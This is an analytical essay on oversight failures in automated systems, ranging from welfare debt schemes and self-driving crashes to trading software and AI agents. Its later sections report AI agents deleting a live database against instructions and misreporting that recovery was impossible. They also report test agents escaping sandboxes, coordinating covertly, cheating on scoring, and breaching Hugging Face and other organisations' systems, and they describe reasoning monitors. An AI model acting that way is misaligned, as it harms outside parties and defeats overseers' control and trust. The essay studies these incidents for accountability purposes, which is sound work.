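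The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (March 2026) found that two senior public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared four others, including Morrison, whom the Royal Commission had referred on suspicion of knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

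This finding matters for organisational oversight. A minister cannot oversee a system using a briefing that leaves out how the system works.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax Administration pays parents towards the cost of childcare in advance and can reclaim the money later. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those that scored highest. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the agency €2.75 million in 2021.

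An official reviewed each application the model selected, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official received no information about why the score was high. The parent could not learn the reason either, because nobody handling the case knew it.

Officials used the score to choose whom to check. If they found a mistake, even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, an all-or-nothing rule allowed them to reclaim a whole year's benefit. Families received bills for tens of thousands of euros, and the agency refused many of them a payment plan because it had labelled them as fraudsters. Appeals did little good for years, because the highest administrative court accepted the rule until October 2019.

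A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. An early official estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. The redress scheme, which pays each recognised victim at least €30,000, has since accepted many more, and its expected cost has grown to several billion euros.

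The model's share of the damage is uncertain. Many families came under suspicion because human investigators had targeted the childcare agency they used, and that did not require an algorithm. The Dutch case is therefore good evidence that a risk score can direct suspicion at foreigners without anyone having to justify it, but counting every victim would overstate the harm the software caused.

### Michigan's MiDAS

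The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began deciding unemployment insurance fraud cases in October 2013 and also searched six years of old claims. People reviewed some of its fraud findings. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state admitted 93 per cent of the findings that no human had reviewed were wrong. At that point the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000 and was still checking the rest.

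The unemployment agency had finished reviewing 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and was returning US$20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

A finding of fraud requires evidence that the person meant to deceive, and a difference between two records is at most evidence that one of them is wrong. MiDAS still added large fines automatically (Bridge Michigan, 2024), and the state collected them from people's pay and tax refunds. The main failure of due process was that the state seized the money before anyone able to change the decision had heard the claimant's side.

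In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants were entitled to compensation (Michigan Public, 2022), and the state agreed to pay US$20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the claimants sued. It covered about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024). Most of the accused received nothing from it, because only people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 could claim.

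### Automation, law or politics

The Social Security Act required the department to use actual fortnightly income, and Robodebt broke that requirement, so the legislation was not to blame. Averaging income would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand. Staff ran a manual version in 2015 that also used the tax office's figures to raise debts against people who did not respond. Carney thinks it is a stretch even to call Robodebt automated decision-making, and cites the social policy scholar Paul Henman, who argues that the scheme was not a failure of technology.

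The Royal Commission gave automation more weight. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports its finding that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did". The two views are compatible, because the averaging rule produced the false debts and automation let the department issue 794,000 of them. The department planned to review 866,857 cases in the first stage alone, which would have taken its officers 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. Officers would also have investigated before demanding money, and would have found many of the mismatches harmless.

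Automation probably also made the policy more attractive. The predicted savings depended on involving almost no staff, so a version with proper checks might never have reached Cabinet.

Bringing people back into the process did not fix the scheme. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but they had no authority to change the averaging rule, and the department kept using it until late 2019. Automation bias cannot explain this, because lawyers and tribunal members had already identified the error.

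A lot of evidence supports the objection that more oversight would have given way to the same political pressure. Ministers wanted savings and had promised to be tough on welfare cheats. Social Services' lawyers gave sound advice in 2014, but in 2017 one of their colleagues wrote the opinion that the department needed. The Ombudsman backed down despite being formally independent. The consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers prepared a critical report that the government never took delivery of. Holmes herself doubted that public service reforms could prevent a repetition unless the government of the day wanted them to work.

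Yet the tribunal members, the outside law firm, the Solicitor-General and the Federal Court all reached the right answer while the same government was in power. The department could ignore a tribunal ruling or set aside the law firm's draft advice, but it could not ignore the Federal Court, which declared in November 2019 that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. So political pressure defeated oversight where the department controlled what the overseers saw or could disregard what they found. An internal compliance team that reported to the same managers would probably have failed too.

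Even the court's power depended on the scheme being illegal. Carney doubts that the accountability system in place before the recent reforms would have stopped a lawful programme with all of Robodebt's other faults, short of a change of government. Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, is a partial example. It counted earnings on the date people received them, so an irregular payday could make someone's benefit swing sharply. The British government declined to redesign the system, saying that rebuilding it would cost too much. Australia's Royal Commission proposed making algorithms public and creating a body to audit automated decisions. The *Government Response* (2023) from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet accepted both at least in principle, but an auditor who finds that a lawful programme is unjust still needs somebody willing to end it.

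### Whether anyone could have found the damage in time

The Michigan case most clearly supports the claim that someone with a duty to check could have found the problem. If 93 per cent of unreviewed findings were wrong, a manager who picked ten at random and phoned the people accused could have expected to find about nine mistakes. This check would have taken a few days and required no knowledge of the software, but MiDAS ran for 22 months without it.

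The legal problem with Robodebt was on file before the scheme began. Much of the damage could still have been avoided even after the public outcry. The department carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's response. Not every review led to a debt, but about four in five reviews took place after the time when, in the Commission's judgement, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. The department found the fault in time, but it had nobody with both the will and the authority to act on it.

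The Dutch record is more mixed. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the Tax Administration, advised that the agency had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The national ombudsman publicly criticised the agency the same year. Both warnings came well before the government began paying compensation. A check of the model's inputs at any time would also have revealed that it used nationality. But until late 2019, the country's highest administrative court sided with the agency on whether the huge repayment demands were lawful. To object earlier, a reviewer would have needed the job of judging whether the demands were fair, not only lawful, and access to the families receiving them.

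## Deaths and injuries: self-driving vehicles and medical devices

Governments eventually refunded many of the false debts, but nobody can undo a death or a stroke. The main doubt about the first claim is also strongest for physical injuries, because human drivers and surgeons hurt people too, and a flawed machine may hurt fewer.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

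The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Its prediction of her path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
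| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Uber's software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly handled Herzberg as a new object with no history. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. It used motorised dummies to train its drivers for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

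With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency, but the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The driver got no warning when the delay began. Once it ended, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether, and by then it was too late. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

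The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and could run both systems together, so its engineers could probably have solved the problem before the crash if somebody had insisted.

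That left the driver as the only safeguard. According to the NTSB, her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test cars with a driver on board, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary.

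Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, the division reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

The division also had a camera pointing at the driver. Managers seldom looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of this driver before the crash. About 23 minutes before it, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Nobody has established whether she did the same on earlier shifts. If she did, a supervisor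 could have seen it in a few minutes of video.

Arizona prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Only the driver received a criminal penalty, although Uber had delayed the emergency braking, removed the second employee and left the footage unwatched.

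### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of one of these taxis. The taxi braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A human driver might also have hit her, but most would have known not to drive on afterwards.

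The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, on a video call but did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but that part failed to play, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the video that day but left the dragging out of its written report. It also left the dragging out of a follow-up report on 11 October, and first reported it in writing on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

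California officials had a similar experience. A Cruise employee telephoned the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, and said that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The commission received the full video on 19 October, after requesting it and learning at a meeting that another state agency was seeking a longer version. Five days later, Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) called that statement misleading.

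Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. The firm found that nobody had intentionally deceived regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, as reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). By Cruise's own summary, its staff did not point out the dragging in their meetings with officials, even though problems with the video had kept officials from seeing it. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding. The admission deserves more weight, because companies rarely admit to a crime they could easily disprove. Cruise did also have a reason to settle, since the agreement let it avoid a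 trial.

The financial penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. The California commission imposed the maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024).

Losing permission to operate had a much greater effect. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and the company then stopped driverless operations nationwide. Michelle Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, and NHTSA later closed its safety investigation, partly because no cars on the road still used the software.

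Cruise had the knowledge and power to oversee its cars, but it also had a reason to keep bad news from outsiders. Its reports omitted the dragging even though some of its employees knew about it, so better sensors or more internal monitoring would not have prevented the omission.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

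In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside and wrote that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

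Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and he admitted he had not been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had already asked Tesla and five other carmakers to get better at detecting inattentive drivers and alerting them.

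Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the federal appeals court. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would expand product liability law by forcing carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

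### A navigation system for sinus surgery

Medical injuries are harder to trace to software, because patients are already ill and operations can go wrong for other reasons. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In the previous three years or so, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

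These reports do not establish that the AI injured anybody. The FDA has not confirmed them, they often lack detail, and several can describe the same event. Surgeons would also have reported more problems if they used the device far more often after 2021, even if it had become no more dangerous.

Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 have sued in Texas, alleging that the system misled their surgeon and contributed to damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. One suit also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology and ignored the surgeon's warnings. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any injury.

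A recall provides firmer evidence of a software fault. In September 2023 Acclarent told hospitals to stop using a particular curette, a scraping instrument, with one version of the software, because the screen could show the curette's tip in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) attributes the fault to a software design change and warns that it could lead to leaks of brain fluid or damage to the base of the skull. The recall makes the patients' allegations more plausible but does not confirm them, because the notice does not mention AI or report any injury, and both lawsuits concern operations that use a balloon to widen the sinus.

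Most AI devices reach the US market without tests on patients, because manufacturers can rely on their similarity to devices that the FDA has already authorised. Researchers cited by Reuters found 182 recalls involving 60 AI devices, and 43 per cent of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The FDA unit that specialised in testing medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025. The manufacturer is best placed to investigate a rise in reports, since it can find out how often surgeons use each version and compare the displayed positions with the real ones.

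### Safer on average

These cases cannot show whether automated driving prevents more injuries than it causes. The best evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared human drivers' crashes with those of Waymo cars over the 56.7 million miles the cars had driven without a human driver by the end of that January. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, they used police records from the same areas and types of road, adjusted for unreported injuries. They counted every crash, whoever was to blame.

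Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. They had 96 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a margin of error from 87 to 99 per cent. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, are similar.

The researchers work for Waymo, but these differences are too large to dismiss for that reason, especially as outsiders can check the crash reports. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so Waymo's advantage over a sober person in a new car is probably smaller. The study also covered too few miles to measure deaths separately. Americans suffer about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance studied. The results apply only to Waymo's cars, not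 to Autopilot, which depends on an attentive driver, or to Uber's 2018 software.

A good average can also hide a fault that needs fixing. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the company's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Nobody was hurt, so injury statistics could not have revealed the problem. The Cruise crash would have counted as one injury crash whether or not the car had dragged the woman. The statistics also depend on honest reporting, and Cruise left the dragging out of reports to NHTSA, the same kind of reports that the Waymo researchers used.

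Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 100 people, while driverless cars covering the same distance would kill 20. Five of the 20 die because of a fault that engineers had noticed but nobody had fixed. The 80 lives saved are a strong reason to use the cars, but the company could have saved five more by fixing the fault. Poor oversight can therefore cause serious harm even when a machine is much safer than the people it replaced.

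The average still matters when deciding what to do about a fault. Taking every car off the road might prevent the five deaths, but many of the 80 that the cars prevent might then occur, so a repair or a temporary limit will often be better than a ban. Uber's experimental car had no such safety record to weigh against stopping, and the company stopped testing on public roads after Herzberg's death. It resumed nine months later with two employees in each car, the Volvo's emergency braking switched on and a top speed of 25 mph.

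## Economic damage: trading software and AI agents acting on live systems

Uber had months to review footage of its test drivers, but trading software can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone works out what is wrong. Most of the oversight therefore has to happen before the software starts.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, traced the loss to one server that a technician had missed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*,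 2013).

One of Knight's programs split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of this program, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counting function to another part of the program, which meant Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. They did not retest Power Peg after the change.

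In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would begin on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. When customers' orders arrived, the seven handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading after it filled the orders. It turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

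From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 automated emails that named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened. It was in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the software kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

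### Limits set in advance

Having people review each trade could not have prevented this. Four million trades in 45 minutes is nearly 1,500 a second, and a person who spent five seconds on each would need 231 days without a break. If the losses mounted evenly, Knight lost about $170,000 a second, so five minutes spent deciding whether to switch off the whole system would have cost about $50 million.

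People can instead decide beforehand what the software may not do, and build in a limit that works without them. If Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at that figure would have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight already knew how to build one, since it had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

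False alarms from automatic limits also delay customers' orders. Somebody has to weigh those delays against the danger, and can do it far better in the weeks before a launch than in the minutes after the market opens.

Knight had people whose job included checking for these risks. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, but they mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault without asking whether other software could send bad orders.

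The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code, so this judgement does not rest only on hindsight.

### Coding agents and live data

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software or on the internet with little step-by-step instruction. Unlike Knight's program, which could only repeat what its code specified, an agent chooses its own steps, which can include steps its user has forbidden.

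In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission. It deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This separation limits what the agent can reach even if it ignores an instruction like Lemkin's.

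Amazon had a similar problem with its coding agent, Kiro. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro change a live system, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Some customers in China could not use a cost-tracking tool for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed the engineer's access permissions, which were broader than intended. It still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a safeguard much like the review by a second technician that Knight lacked.

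### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The safety test measured how well the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI turns off some of the usual safeguards for these tests to see what its models can do without them.

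OpenAI had assumed that the agents could not reach the internet or communicate with one another. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that it had tested beforehand. However, it let them install software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. The agents found ways to use this service to exchange messages and get online.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents tried to cheat instead, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was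 scored. They had misjudged the scoring, so the break-in would not have improved their results.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had received several earlier warnings.

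| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in a security test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
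| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI stopped the test, made the connection with Hugging Face and disclosed it |

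The June alert is the strongest evidence that oversight could have prevented the attack. Two weeks before the break-in, staff had linked the suspicious activity to the test, and they had time to stop it. Speed was much less of a problem than at Knight, because the attack on Hugging Face itself lasted about two and a half days.

One of OpenAI's best safeguards was software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. OpenAI used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests, where it had also removed other safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with knowledge of what the agents did.

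METR's investigation cannot establish who inside OpenAI should have acted, because OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own response to the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, so most of the public evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes, but it may have left some out. METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to carry it out.

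OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all training and tests where they use software tools. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. A pause after 30 minutes would have been soon enough in the Hugging Face case but far too late in Knight's. OpenAI eventually wants to make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic.

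### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review the records of 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest case dated from April, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

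Anthropic's sandbox failed for a simpler reason than OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped to run the tests, left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The two companies shared responsibility for the set-up, and neither made sure that this description was true.

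Trying to open an ordinary website from inside the sandbox before each test would probably have exposed Anthropic's mistake in a minute. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents got out through previously unknown weaknesses. A company that tests agents on breaking into systems needs to check the sandbox before the test and watch it during the test.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, which it had delegated to AI agents, missed the case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents. The size of that search is reassuring, but the first search had also looked thorough. METR is investigating these incidents too. Anthropic has given it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. This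 gives METR a broader remit than it had at OpenAI.

### The model or its permissions

Amazon's defence raises the question of how much of the damage in each of these cases came from the model's behaviour and how much from the access people gave it.

There is good evidence that the way a model is set up affects the risk of an attack. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often its models try to break into surrounding systems and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had neither. Anthropic's models could not have reached anybody's systems if the internet connection had been off.

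Yet models with similar access behaved differently. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Paganini (2026) notes in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the three Claude models in Anthropic's first disclosure also differed in how they behaved once there was evidence that their targets were real. In September Anthropic judged that its models had discounted such evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. The technology firm noze argues in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* that this contradicts Anthropic's July explanation. The two accounts are compatible if the misconfiguration gave the models access and their own tendencies determined how they used it.

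A British case suggests that settings are not the only cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. However, the model was running without its cyber safeguards, so settings also played some part.

Training can produce such tendencies. OpenAI found that during training, its agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and that training sometimes rewarded this. OpenAI had not intended this, but it had designed the tasks and the rewards.

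The damage required both a reckless model and a way out of its sandbox, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages. Permissions are usually quicker to fix, since a company can withdraw access in minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer and may not work. But an agent that needs access to do its job will always have some opportunity to misuse it. Even a hundredfold reduction, if it applied evenly to the 700 attackers at OpenAI, would leave about seven, and one agent may be enough to start an attack.

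The distinction between the model and its settings matters most when different organisations control them. A business that buys a coding agent can restrict its access but cannot retrain it. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models and decided how to test them, so the company is still responsible if the settings are blamed instead of the model.

### Who bears the loss

Knight paid for most of its own mistake, and much of the money it lost went to the people it traded with. The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It merged with another trading firm the year after the error. The $12 million penalty, which the SEC (2013) described as its first action under the 2010 rule, was small compared with the loss. Knight's orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than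 10 per cent, so other investors gained or lost depending on which side of a trade they were on.

A firm that expects to bear such a loss has a strong reason to prevent it, but that is not always enough. Knight skipped a double-check that would have cost almost nothing, even though it had already had an expensive warning. Managers easily neglect a disaster that has never happened to them. A firm also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has less reason to prevent damage beyond the point of bankruptcy.

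A company has less incentive to prevent accidents when other people bear some of the losses. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and prevents an accident that has a one in ten chance of happening each year. The accident would cost the company $2 million and other people $20 million. The safeguard prevents an average of $2.2 million of damage a year, more than twice its cost. But only $200,000 of that damage would fall on the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will not buy the safeguard.

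The attack on Hugging Face resembles this example, though nobody has published a full account of the damage. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, while Hugging Face had to fight off the intruders and replace stolen credentials. OpenAI later paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security work. Those disruptions give it a reason to be more careful, but most of them arose because the attack became public.

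On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that harms the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI works. The European Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their testing. Both companies have signed the voluntary White House Accord, which commits them to outside audits.

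OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Anthropic's disclosures support the point that OpenAI is not alone, but they are a poor defence against the claim that the attack was foreseeable, since a danger known across an industry is easier to foresee. OpenAI's better argument may be that the agents used previously unknown weaknesses, but this does not explain why the test continued after the June alert. The court has not yet ruled on these arguments.

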